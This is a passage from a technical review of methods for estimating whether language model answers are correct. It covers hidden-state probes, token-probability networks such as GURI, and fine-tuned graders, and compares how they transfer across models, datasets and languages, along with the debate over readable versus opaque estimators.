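On a new dataset, the grader still ranks answers almost as well but is no longer well calibrated. About 700 labelled answers are enough to restore most of the calibration. Xiao and colleagues take this as a sign that graders transfer better between model families than between datasets. That is true of calibration, but the loss in ranking is small even when compared with a shared grader trained on TriviaQA itself, which scores 0.905.

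Training on both datasets together raised AUROC slightly on each, to 0.898 on MMLU and 0.910 on TriviaQA. It made calibration on TriviaQA a little worse, raising ECE from 0.029 to 0.046.

### Does a model know more about its own answers than another model does?

If a language model had private information about whether its answers were right, using a different model to judge them would always lose some of that information. Xiao and colleagues tested this by training Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to each predict both its own correctness on MMLU and the other's. The two models have the same number of layers and the same hidden state size, so fine-tuning should affect them similarly.

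| Whose answers | Predictor | AUROC, question only | AUROC, question and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama's | Llama | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| | Qwen | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Qwen's | Llama | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| | Qwen | 0.763 | 0.838 |

Qwen predicts Llama's correctness better than Llama does, especially when it is given the responses. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, as it answers 83.5% of MMLU questions correctly and Llama answers 78.3%. They conclude that models have little or no privileged knowledge of their own correctness.

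Their main comparison is weaker evidence than the table. Given only the question, Llama predicts its own correctness with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicts Llama's correctness with 78.2% accuracy. But Llama gets 78.3% of the questions right, so predicting "correct" every time would be slightly more accurate than either model.

The AUROCs also need some care, because Qwen may be a better predictor in general and one model's answers may be easier to predict than the other's. Both effects cancel in the average

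self-advantage = ½ × [(Llama on Llama + Qwen on Qwen) − (Llama on Qwen + Qwen on Llama)].

With only the question as input, this is ½ × (1.510 − 1.485), or about 0.01. The same calculation gives 0.009 for the pair Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and 0.005 for the pair Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3-8B. Each value is small enough to be due to chance, but all three are positive, so the results don't rule out a slight advantage.

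With the responses included, the self-advantage is negative, about −0.02 for the large pair and −0.01 for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. If a model gave a wrong answer because of false information stored in it, the same information will probably affect how it grades that answer. Another experiment by Xiao and colleagues, with five small models and no fine-tuning, fits this explanation. Qwen3-8B was the best judge of every model's answers, but its AUROC was lowest on its own answers (0.794, compared with 0.819 to 0.844 on the others).

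Ashuach and colleagues wrote partly in reply to an earlier version of this work. They argue that testing on all questions hides privileged knowledge, because models mostly get the same questions right and wrong. On factual questions where two models disagree, they found an advantage of about 5% of the remaining distance to a perfect score. This is at most about 0.03 in AUROC, averaged over the layers.

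The advantage also grows with depth. It is near zero in the early layers and becomes reliably positive from about a quarter to two fifths of the way through the network. This fits the proposed explanation that the private information comes from retrieving memorized facts. However, testing only on disagreements exaggerates the advantage.

More published evidence concerns predicting a model's behaviour in general than predicting whether its answers are correct, and that evidence is mixed. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own responses to prompts, and trained a second model on the same records of the first one's behaviour. The first model predicted itself better than the second did. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) applied the same test to predictions of whether changing a prompt would change the response, and found that neither Qwen3-8B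 nor Llama 3.1 8B had an advantage in predicting itself. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its answers help other models predict its behaviour more than explanations from models of other families that gave the same answers. None of these experiments tested predictions of correctness, and a model could predict what it will write well without being able to tell whether it is true.

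Other studies show that a model's confidence contains information about whether its answers are correct, but not that the model has private access to this information. In *No Answer Needed*, Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on hidden states at the end of the question, and these predicted success on trivia and unfamiliar knowledge datasets better than verbalized confidence and black-box baselines did. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), models stated higher confidence on questions about famous subjects than about obscure ones. Among the obscure subjects, confidence was unrelated to fame, but models were still slightly more confident when they knew the particular fact, with a correlation of 0.13. To show private access, either study would have to test whether another model, given the same questions, predicted the first model's correctness less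 accurately.

A record of a model's past results seems to help an estimator much more than being that model does. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026), models' stated confidence had a correlation of 0.04 with accuracy before training, while the estimates of models trained on their own results had a correlation of 0.73. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gave models their own measured history and asked them to predict their future behaviour. Their average correlation was 0.19, while Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.28 using the same histories. Past results also helped an untrained Qwen3-32B predict correctness. When Xiao and colleagues showed it five similar questions with Gemma 3 27B's graded answers, its AUROC on that model's answers rose from 0.725 to 0.796. The smaller Qwen3-8B gained nothing from such examples.

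Privileged knowledge is therefore a minor consideration when choosing an estimator. It may add 0.01 to 0.03 to AUROC on factual questions, while a better grader can add far more. In Xiao and colleagues' untrained comparison, Gemma 3 4B ranks its own answers with an AUROC of 0.587, while Qwen3-8B ranks the same answers with an AUROC of 0.822.

### Judging a strong model with a weak model's activations

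If another model's hidden states are nearly as informative as the target's own, a probe on a small open model could estimate confidence for a commercial model whose activations outsiders can't see. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Systematic Assessment of Weak-to-Strong Confidence Prediction in Large Language Models*, using fifteen open models as predictors, two stronger models as targets and six benchmarks. A lightweight probe on the small model's embedding of the question predicts whether the stronger model will answer correctly. The probe never sees the answer, so it is an assessor in the sense used earlier.

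With embeddings from models as small as Llama 3 8B, the probe reaches an AUROC of 0.834 on TriviaQA but only 0.643 on MMLU. It is also weaker on SuperGPQA and other benchmarks that require a lot of reasoning. This fits the general pattern that it is easier to predict from the question whether a model knows a fact than whether it will reason correctly. Fine-tuning may extract more information from the question than a probe does. In Xiao and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models reached AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.76 on MMLU from the question alone, though for different target models.

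Zhu and colleagues found that performance depends less on the small model's size than on how well its embeddings match the strong model's pattern of successes. A user would therefore have to try several small models on labelled data.

Although the probe uses another model's activations, it too must be trained on the strong model's graded answers, and it transfers poorly to new datasets. The same researchers wrote in *Weak-to-Strong Confidence Prediction* (2024) that a frontier model's chance of being right "can be predicted with high accuracy from smaller, weaker models". Their 2026 paper more modestly recommends the probes as "lightweight in-distribution confidence estimators".

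### Using the words a model nearly chose

Some companies sell access to a model's token probabilities but not to its activations. *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (Goldshtein, Grunbaum and colleagues, 2026) presents GURI, an opaque estimator for this situation. It builds on LOS-Net, an earlier network that takes as input the probabilities of the most likely tokens at every step of an answer, but not the identities of those tokens.

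Suppose a model gives "big" a probability of 0.6 and "small" 0.4. Another time it gives "big" 0.6 and "huge" 0.4. LOS-Net receives the same numbers in both cases, although the model is undecided about the facts in the first and only about the wording in the second. GURI adds the identities of the tokens in four steps:

1. At each position in the answer, it takes the ten most likely tokens and their probabilities.
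2. It splits the text of each token with one fixed tokenizer, because different models divide text differently. The same word then gets the same pieces whichever model produced it.
3. Every piece has a fixed code of 3,072 random numbers. GURI averages the codes of a token's pieces and scales the result to length 1.
4. A small network turns each code and its probability into a single number. A transformer then reads these numbers across the whole answer and returns the probability that it is correct.

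When the training and test answers come from the same model, GURI has an average AUROC of 0.791 over three open models and three datasets, compared with 0.721 for LOS-Net. For GPT-4.1, GURI averages 0.718 and LOS-Net averages 0.674.

The random codes contain no information about which words have similar meanings, which makes them a strange choice given the example of "big" and "huge". Goldshtein and colleagues also tried codes from a trained language model, which do contain this information, and these did slightly worse in all nine cases. The trained codes weren't scaled to length 1, which may have affected the comparison. GURI may therefore be learning that certain tokens tend to appear among the candidates when an answer is right or wrong, which has little to do with judging whether the candidates mean the same thing. These patterns could easily differ between models and datasets.

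The transfer results are consistent with that. Goldshtein and colleagues applied each trained network, without further training, to every other combination of model and dataset. The table gives average AUROCs. The first column of results is for a simple confidence score based on the target model's token probabilities, such as their mean or minimum.

| What differs between training and test | Target model's token probabilities | LOS-Net | GURI |
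|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.602 | 0.735 | 0.799 |
| Model | 0.602 | 0.570 | 0.692 |
| Dataset (HotpotQA and TriviaQA) | 0.623 | 0.696 | 0.733 |
| Model and dataset (HotpotQA and TriviaQA) | 0.623 | 0.572 | 0.621 |
| Dataset (to or from Natural Questions with passages) | 0.591 | 0.530 | 0.529 |
| Model and dataset (to or from Natural Questions with passages) | 0.591 | 0.516 | 0.510 |

When only the language model changes, GURI beats the target model's token probabilities in 17 of 18 transfers, while LOS-Net beats them in seven. GURI also beats the transferred LOS-Net in 17. It loses both comparisons in the same transfer, when it is trained on Ministral and applied to Llama's answers on HotpotQA. There it scores 0.497, no better than guessing. Goldshtein and colleagues checked that the codes had loaded properly but couldn't explain the failure.

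The simple confidence score is easy to beat, though. A GURI trained on another model scores 0.107 lower on average than one trained on the model being tested, a drop more than five times the average for Pedapati and colleagues' regressions. It beats a LOS-Net trained on the model being tested in only five of the 18 transfers. Someone with labelled answers from the new model would usually do better to train even the older LOS-Net on them than to reuse a GURI from another model.

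The experiment may make transfer look harder than it is. Goldshtein and colleagues prevented the open models from stopping when they had finished, so every response has exactly 100 tokens. Both networks therefore also process the text after the answer, and different models probably write different kinds of text there. The labels also complicate the result, because a response counts as correct if the reference answer appears anywhere in those 100 tokens.

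GURI's advantage over token probabilities disappears, on average, when both the model and the dataset change. Between HotpotQA and TriviaQA, GURI averages 0.621 and token probabilities average 0.623, with individual GURI transfers ranging from 0.43 to 0.73. In transfers involving Natural Questions, GURI is close to guessing even when the model stays the same. Those transfers also change whether the model gets a passage with the question, so we can't tell whether the new questions or the change in passages caused the failure.

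## Does an estimator trained on one task work on another?

GURI's failure on Natural Questions is one case of a wider problem. People train an estimator on answers to one set of questions and then use it on others, which may cover a different subject or call for a different kind of answer.

### Ranking, level and meaning

An estimator can get worse in three ways when the task changes. It may rank answers less well, which lowers AUROC. Its probabilities may be consistently too high or too low, which raises ECE. The relationship between a signal and correctness may also change, so that a signal that indicated wrong answers on the first task no longer does on the second.

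Suppose an estimator's only input is whether repeated samples agree. On both the old task and the new one, the samples agree for 80% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. But the target model gets 800 of 1,000 answers right on the old task and only 300 of 1,000 on the new one.

| | Samples agree | Samples disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Old task: right and wrong answers | 640 and 40 | 160 and 160 |
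| Confidence learned from the old task | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| New task: right and wrong answers | 240 and 140 | 60 and 560 |
| Accuracy on the new task | 0.63 | 0.10 |

The AUROC is 0.80 on both tasks, but ECE rises from 0 to 0.37. To see why, write the estimate in terms of odds:

odds of being right, given the signal = overall odds of being right × P(signal | right) / P(signal | wrong).

Agreement multiplies the odds by 4 on both tasks, but the overall odds fall from 4 (800 to 200) to 3/7. In a logistic regression, this affects only the constant b, which should fall by log(4 ÷ (3/7)), or 2.23. Temperature scaling can't make this correction, because it leaves a confidence of 0.50 unchanged.

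If the samples on another task agree for 60% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, the AUROC falls to 0.60, and changing the constant won't raise it. If the percentages are reversed, the AUROC is 0.40 and agreement predicts error, much as a high answer probability did when Althoubi turned reasoning on.

### Good ranking with bad probabilities

Zhou and colleagues' assessors lost both ranking and calibration on new benchmarks, while Chauhan and colleagues' combinations of scores kept nearly all of their AUROC on a companion dataset. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) reports both ranking and calibration for an interpretable estimator under several changes of task. The target models are agents that take several steps and write code to use tools. The estimator is a logistic regression that predicts success from 48 features of the token probabilities, such as the model's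 certainty in its last step and how much its certainty changed between steps.

The table compares a regression trained on the test dataset with one trained on other data. Both use a penalty that drops the less useful features.

| Trained on → tested on | AUROC, trained on test dataset | AUROC, transferred | ECE, trained on test dataset | ECE, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA → HotpotQA | 0.729 | 0.732 | 0.082 | 0.070 |
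| SimpleQA → StrategyQA | 0.665 | 0.681 | 0.055 | 0.064 |
| SimpleQA → GPQA | 0.706 | 0.629 | 0.102 | 0.304 |
| MMLU-Pro → MATH-500 | 0.816 | 0.792 | 0.048 | 0.081 |
| MMLU-Pro → Humanity's Last Exam | 0.644 | 0.645 | 0.031 | 0.504 |
| MMLU-Pro → StrategyQA | 0.665 | 0.689 | 0.055 | 0.028 |

The transferred regressions lose only 0.01 AUROC on average, but their average ECE almost triples. Nearly all of that increase comes from GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions.

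Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure on Humanity's Last Exam to a difference in reasoning between multiple-choice and open questions. But that difference should also have changed the ranking, which stayed the same. A drop in accuracy is a simpler explanation. The regression trained on Humanity's Last Exam ranks poorly but has a squared error of only 0.090, which suggests that the agents solve about a tenth of the questions, so a constant fitted to MMLU-Pro would be far too high.

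On GPQA, the ranking suffers as well, and recalibration wouldn't recover the lost 0.08 in AUROC.

### Learning which questions are hard

An estimator's ranking of answers is most likely to get worse on a new task when the estimator has learned which questions in its training set are hard. *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (Nguyen, 2026) tested this with three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Nguyen wanted to run a cheap model locally and send only the doubtful questions to an expensive one.

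For each model, Nguyen trained a logistic regression on 1,000 labelled MMLU-Pro questions to predict from a question's embedding whether the model would answer correctly. Nguyen compared it with two signals that need no training: the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, and the probability of "yes" when the model is asked, before answering, whether it can answer correctly. The table gives the average AUROC over the three models.

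| | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on question embeddings, trained on MMLU-Pro | 0.662 | 0.546 |
| Asking the model in advance | 0.605 | 0.703 |
| Log-probability of the answer | 0.681 | 0.782 |

The trained regression does much better on a new model than on a new dataset. When trained on Qwen's results, it still scored 0.663 to 0.675 for Llama and Mistral on MMLU-Pro. On trivia, it is close to guessing. Many of the same questions are hard for different models, but learning which exam questions are hard apparently doesn't help the regression with trivia.

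The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training, though, because the log-probability comes from the finished answer, which the regression doesn't use. The log-probability needs no training, so its rise to 0.782 shows that it suits trivia better, not that it transferred. Nguyen also didn't train a regression on TriviaQA, so the regression's fall to 0.546 could be partly because success at trivia is hard to predict from the question. This effect is probably small, because APRICOT reached 0.71 to 0.74 from trivia questions alone, though with other target models.

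More labels from MMLU-Pro don't help much even on MMLU-Pro:

| Labelled questions | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.757 | 0.624 | 0.484 | 0.622 |
| 50 | 0.511 | 0.470 | 0.624 | 0.535 |
| 100 | 0.609 | 0.692 | 0.671 | 0.657 |
| 250 | 0.654 | 0.681 | 0.566 | 0.634 |
| 500 | 0.653 | 0.623 | 0.650 | 0.642 |
| About 1,000 | 0.620 | 0.646 | 0.649 | 0.638 |
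| None (log-probability) | 0.714 | 0.650 | 0.678 | 0.681 |

The regression exceeds the log-probability for Llama with 100 and 250 labels and for Qwen with 25, although Nguyen writes that it never does. These exceptions seem to be due to which questions happened to be in a small training set, because AUROC for Qwen drops by 0.25 when the number of labels rises from 25 to 50. The average is flat from 100 labels onwards, so better inputs would probably improve this regression more than additional data would.

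### When a probe points in the wrong direction

A hidden-state probe can use the answer as well as the question, but its weights may still fit only one dataset. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained linear probes on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and tested them on two sets of exam-style questions, SciQ and CommonsenseQA, and on FEVER, a set of claims to verify. The researchers supplied the right and wrong answers, so the results concern recognizing a correct answer rather than predicting the model's own success.

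| Target model | Tested on TruthfulQA | Trained on TruthfulQA, tested on the others | Trained on several datasets, tested on one left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.751 | 0.509 | 0.561 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.924 | 0.621 | 0.729 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.970 | 0.648 | 0.799 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.877 | 0.532 | 0.848 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.901 | 0.660 | 0.905 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.930 | 0.394 | 0.806 |

The probes that did well on TruthfulQA are often close to guessing on other datasets. Probes fitted to each of those datasets scored between 0.61 and 0.96, so the hidden states still contain information about whether an answer is correct, but it lies along a different direction from the one used for TruthfulQA.

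Transfer fails most clearly on HaluEval, where each question comes with a passage. A probe trained on TruthfulQA scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on HaluEval, which is worse than guessing, while a probe trained on HaluEval itself scored 0.99. Cho and colleagues left HaluEval out of their transfer averages, so the table omits the worst failure.

Training on several datasets at once recovers much of the loss, raising the average AUROC for the five larger models from 0.57 to 0.82. A possible explanation is that each dataset's direction is the sum of a part common to all datasets and a part specific to that dataset. If the common part has size 1 and the specific part has size 2, a probe trained on one dataset gives the specific part twice as much weight. Adding the directions from three datasets gives the common part a weight of 3 and each specific part a weight of 2. This explanation assumes that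 a common part exists. GPT-2 and its larger versions gained at most 0.05 from joint training, possibly because they are too small or were not trained to follow instructions.

Cho and colleagues compare joint training only with training on TruthfulQA, an unusual dataset, so some of the gain may come from including a dataset that resembles the test questions rather than from variety. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on this point because it keeps the amount of training data constant. Its two tasks were answering questions and summarizing articles.

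The table shows prediction rejection ratios (0 is random, 1 is perfect) on short answers for a small neural network like Azaria and Mitchell's, applied to a middle layer of the language model.

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| The test dataset's own training questions | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Several other datasets, from both tasks | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Several datasets, all from the other task | 0.35 | 0.30 |
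| One other dataset from the same task | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| One dataset from the other task | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| None (probability of the answer) | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Training a probe on several datasets from other tasks works better than training it on one dataset from the target task, so variety seems to help. But even with the most varied training, the probe predicts correctness less well than the probability the model assigns to its answer, which needs no training. Stacey and colleagues tested eleven trained methods on short answers, with two models and four kinds of distribution shift. In those 88 comparisons, only one trained method beat this probability, by 0.02.

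In the same experiments, the choice of layer mattered much more when a probe was tested on a different task from the one it was trained on. For Llama, a probe on the last layer scored 0.54 when trained and tested on the same dataset, and a probe on the middle layer scored 0.63. When trained on the other task, the last-layer probe scored −0.14 and the middle-layer probe scored 0.35. A developer who tested only on the training task might therefore underestimate how much the choice of layer matters.

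On long answers, the middle-layer probe's score for Llama falls from 0.32 to between 0.03 and 0.12 when the probe is trained on a different task. Marking the test answers with a judge model instead of an automatic consistency score raises the transferred scores only to between 0.08 and 0.14.

### Trivia and inference

Transfer can also work in only one direction. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* gives an example from Gemma 3 27B. The probe uses the hidden state just after an answer to predict whether the model will call that answer correct when asked. The two tasks are trivia and MNLI, in which the model must decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither.

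| | Tested on trivia | Tested on MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on trivia | 0.986 | 0.587 |
| Trained on MNLI | 0.934 | 0.868 |

The paper suggests that the MNLI probe learned something general, while the trivia probe learned something specific to trivia. The model's verdicts may also just be easier to predict on trivia, so that even a probe poorly suited to trivia does well there. The angle between the two probes' weights can't determine which explanation is right, since probes with very different weights can give similar scores. The weights are almost perpendicular (cosine 0.13), yet one transfer nearly succeeds. For TruthfulQA and HaluEval, the cosine had an absolute value of 0.08, and transfer failed badly.

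These AUROCs measure how well the probe predicts the model's verdict, not whether the answer is right. Gemma endorsed 68% of its wrong trivia answers, so the difference is large. The study also trained probes to predict which wrong answers the model would correct on a second attempt. Among the wrong answers the model changed, those probes had AUROCs of 0.477 and 0.547 when tested on a different task, about the level of guessing.

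### From French to Japanese

Changing the language hurts a probe's performance less than most changes of dataset do. In *Shared Doubt*, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) trained a linear probe on a model's answers to French questions and tested it on five other languages. The probe takes a weighted average of the hidden states from all layers at the last token of the answer. The table gives the results for Qwen3 8B on open-ended exam questions. The scores in brackets are for probes trained and tested on the same language.

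| Language | Model's accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| Spanish | 0.26 | 0.74 (0.77) | 0.21 (0.17) |
| English | 0.40 | 0.72 (0.76) | 0.24 (0.19) |
| Polish | 0.23 | 0.75 (0.79) | 0.27 (0.16) |
| Russian | 0.22 | 0.72 (0.80) | 0.42 (0.14) |
| Japanese | 0.22 | 0.72 (0.79) | 0.31 (0.16) |

The average loss in AUROC is 0.05. On a second dataset, of real search queries, it is 0.08, mostly because of a loss of 0.23 on Japanese. Both datasets contain the same questions in every language, so the subject and the format stay the same. That probably explains much of why the losses are smaller here than in the failures on HaluEval and MNLI.

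Kyriakou and colleagues conclude from a larger set of language pairs that ranking gets worse as the languages become more distant, while calibration depends on how much the model's accuracy differs between the two languages. The table fits the second claim poorly. The model's accuracy in English is the furthest from its accuracy in French, but English has one of the smaller increases in ECE. Russian has by far the largest increase, although the model's accuracy in Russian is close to its accuracy in French.

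A shift in the hidden states themselves could explain this. Suppose that writing in Russian adds the same vector c to every hidden state h. The probe's total then becomes

w · (h + c) + b = (w · h + b) + w · c.

The log-odds of every Russian answer shift by the same amount, w · c, so their ranking stays the same but all the probabilities are wrong. An estimator can therefore lose its calibration even if the model is equally accurate on both tasks.

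### Families of tasks

Several studies have tried to work out which tasks are similar enough for transfer. *Confidence is Not Universal*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, trained language models to state better confidence in their own answers. It found two families of tasks, those that depend on reasoning and those where the model must retrieve or copy information. Training on one task helped with others in the same family, but training across families made confidence less well calibrated and answers less accurate. A separate estimator can't make the answers less accurate, because it doesn't change the target model.

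The study restored transfer between the families by having the model treat uncertainty about its reasoning separately from uncertainty about where the evidence is. This suggests that using one number for both caused part of the problem.

*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar limit for hidden states. Their confidence information transferred between datasets that need similar reasoning, but gave no stable benefit across factual recall, logic and mathematics.

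Transfer may depend less on the subject of the questions than on their form. In *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models* (2025), models trained on general knowledge, mathematics and trivia also gave better confidence estimates on medical and legal questions. But learning to give a number for one answer didn't help them choose which of two answers was more likely to be right, and learning to choose didn't help them give a number. Zhang and colleagues' regression also transferred well from MMLU-Pro to StrategyQA, which covers different material but also has short, fixed-form answers.

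Readable rules also work less well outside the task family they came from. *Confidence over Time* (2026) searches for patterns in how confidence rises and falls during a chain of reasoning, and writes them as explicit rules. Patterns found on BIG-Bench Hard gave clearly worse calibration on other tasks than patterns found on those tasks themselves. Patterns typical of wrong reasoning transferred better than patterns typical of right reasoning, so reusing only the wrong-reasoning patterns worked better than reusing both.

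### When disagreement isn't a sign of error

The failures described so far could have come from training, but *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) shows that signals with no training can fail too, because different causes can produce the same number. The study tested 16 signals on five models, using 539 questions written in three versions. One version has a single right answer, another has several and asks for any one of them, and the third leaves out so much that nobody could answer it without asking for more information.

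The table gives average prediction rejection ratios for four of the signals. In the last column, half the questions are ambiguous and half have a single answer.

| | One right answer | Several right answers | Half ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
| Number of meaning groups | 0.448 | 0.302 | 0.336 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

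All 16 signals get worse on average in both cases, and the paper reports a similar pattern for AUROC. The two cases have opposite causes. A model asked to name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War may give each a probability of 0.5 because both are correct. A model that is uncertain between a right answer and a wrong one would produce the same probabilities. With N equally good answers, each gets a probability of 1/N, and the signals count this spread as uncertainty.

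With ambiguous questions, the signals don't indicate doubt when they should. If someone asks when the war ended without saying which war, the model usually picks one and answers consistently. The study counts any such answer as wrong, even if it matches what the person meant, and counts only a request for clarification as right. Correctness is therefore defined slightly differently for these questions.

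Some results differ from the averages. For Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B, a few signals did slightly better on questions with several right answers than on questions with one, and GPT-4.1's verbalized confidence still worked well. But a user cannot tell from any of the usual signals why samples disagree. A regression could include the number of right answers as a feature, but it would need to give disagreement less weight when that number is high. This requires an interaction between the two features, which a plain weighted sum does not include.

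### Joint training, recalibration or an untrained signal

Joint training needs labelled answers from several tasks, but none from the new one. It improved Zhang and colleagues' regression as well as the probes. They trained the regression on seven datasets and tested it on GAIA, a benchmark of open-ended tasks that require planning and tools. Compared with training on SimpleQA or MMLU-Pro alone, ECE fell from about 0.26 to 0.12 and AUROC rose from 0.62 to 0.65. A regression trained on GAIA itself had a better AUROC (0.69) but a slightly worse ECE (0.14), perhaps because there were few GAIA results to learn from.

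Recalibrating an estimator takes fewer labels if it still ranks answers well on the new task. Xiao and colleagues recovered most of their grader's calibration with about 700 labels, and correcting only the constant should take fewer. With 100 labelled answers, the standard error of the estimated accuracy is at most 0.05, which is small compared with an error of 0.5 on Humanity's Last Exam.

Recalibration can even improve ranking when answers from several tasks go into one queue. With 1,000 answers from each task in the opening example, using the confidences learned from the old task for both gives an AUROC of 0.80 over the combined answers. Correcting the new task's confidences to 0.63 and 0.10 raises it to 0.88. The order within each task doesn't change, but a reviewer now sees the doubtful answers from the harder task first.

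When the ranking is poor, the remaining choice without new training is an untrained signal. One candidate comes from Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*. An attention head is a part of the network that spreads a total weight of 1 over the earlier tokens. If the weights are p₁, p₂ and so on, the spread is

1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …).

An attention head's spread is 0 when all its weight is on one token and 0.9 when the weight is even over ten. The score is the average spread over all heads, and a higher score means lower confidence. According to Ostmeier and colleagues, useful attention patterns gradually become narrow during training, so a wide spread suggests that the answer depends on something the model hasn't learned well.

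The table sets transferred estimators beside untrained signals. The figures are AUROCs, and the rows aren't comparable with one another.

| Study | Trained elsewhere | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen: trivia, three models | 0.546 | 0.782 (log-probability) |
| Cho and colleagues: three datasets, Qwen2 7B | 0.905 (joint training) | 0.93–0.95 (P(True)) |
| Kyriakou and colleagues: Spanish, Russian and Japanese | 0.740 | 0.767 (answer probability) |
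| Ostmeier and colleagues: average transferred result | 0.739 | 0.736 (attention spread) |
| Zhang and colleagues: GAIA | 0.647 (joint training) | 0.607 (last-step probability) |

The untrained signal is ahead or nearly tied in four of the five, but it would need recalibration before anyone could use it as a probability. In the three languages above, the answer probability had an ECE of 0.56 to 0.62, compared with 0.16 to 0.42 for the transferred probe. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that verbalized confidence is also miscalibrated. The eleven models it studied were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones.

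Falling back on the answer's probability or P(True) also fails on some tasks. On Stacey and colleagues' long answers, the answer's probability ranked no better than chance, and on TruthfulQA, P(True) for Qwen2 7B had an AUROC of 0.48. A small labelled sample from the new task can help a user choose an estimator. With 100 right and 100 wrong answers, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.75 is about 0.03. A sample of that size is enough to detect the gap in Nguyen's results but not the gap in Kyriakou and colleagues'.

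### The missing comparison between readable and opaque estimators

These results don't show that readable estimators transfer better, because the changes of task were very different. Zhang and colleagues' regression lost 0.01 in AUROC on average, while Cho and colleagues' probes often fell to the level of guessing. But moving from SimpleQA to HotpotQA is a much smaller step than moving from popular misconceptions to claims that need checking. The readable rules in *Confidence over Time* didn't transfer well either.

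Zhou and colleagues directly compared two assessors, which are estimators that use only the question. On new benchmarks, their logistic regression on demand ratings ranked slightly better than their fine-tuned network. For estimators that also evaluate the answer, no study seems to have trained an interpretable estimator and an opaque one on the same labels and then tested both on the same new task.

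Two studies come close to comparing how well interpretable and opaque estimators transfer to new tasks. Ostmeier and colleagues fitted the same kind of logistic regression to attention spreads and to hidden states. But the attention-spread regression is hard to interpret, because it has one weight per attention head (1,024 for Llama 3.1 8B) and nobody knows what most of the heads do. Zhang and colleagues trained both a regression and neural networks on the agents' records, but they report transfer results only for the regression. A full comparison would require fitting an interpretable estimator, such as Pedapati and colleagues' eleven-feature regression, and a fine-tuned grader to the same answers, then comparing each on new tasks with a version of itself trained on those tasks.

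## What does a readable estimator tell its user?

A readable estimator might be worth having even if it ranked answers no better than an opaque one. The invented rule used earlier lowers the confidence when five answers fall into more meaning groups and raises it when they share more words. When the confidence is 0.08, a user can check the score and see that the answers fell into four groups and shared few words. A developer who reads the weights of such a rule might find a shortcut, such as a large weight on answer length. Anyone who knows that language models repeat their mistakes can also foresee that the rule will fail when all five answers are identical and wrong, because it will give them its highest possible confidence, 0.88. Users and developers would have to run experiments to learn any of this about a fine-tuned grader such as Pinocchio.

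### The case for readable models, and the reply

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues against the common practice of training an opaque model and then a second model to explain it. The explanation can't be perfectly faithful to the original model, because if it were, the original would be unnecessary. If the explanation is right 90% of the time, the user can't tell which 10% of cases it gets wrong. Even an explanation that matches every prediction may use different features from the original model. For example, journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin notes that COMPAS may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

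Rudin also disputes that readable models are usually less accurate. When a team predicted failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%, but reading the models helped the team correct its data, which improved the predictions significantly. Random forests beat logistic regression on named confidence scores by only 0.006 and 0.004 in AUROC, which is consistent with Rudin's view. These results don't show whether the view holds for fine-tuned graders, which work from raw text.

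Rudin also argues that users need to know what information a model leaves out. COMPAS, for example, doesn't use the seriousness of the current charge, and a judge who doesn't know this can't adjust for it correctly. Similarly, if a person reviewing a language model's answers notices that a question rests on a false premise, a readable rule shows whether the confidence score already accounts for it.

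The main reply is that users need a reliable score more than an explanation, and that testing measures reliability directly. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies because of a plausible theory that clinical trials later refuted. By the same reasoning, testing an estimator on a thousand labelled answers shows how well calibrated it is, which reading its weights does not. The logistic regression on agents' token probabilities had named features, but its weights could not have revealed how badly calibrated it would be on Humanity's Last Exam, whereas a hundred labelled answers would have.

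Rudin gives the example of a neural network trained on X-rays that relied on the word "portable" in the images, which identifies the type of equipment and not the disease. Rudin writes that an interpretable model would have exposed this shortcut, but the researchers found it in the neural network anyway. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* adds that even an approximate explanation can make doctors more accurate when they work with an opaque system.

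### Different weights, nearly the same predictions

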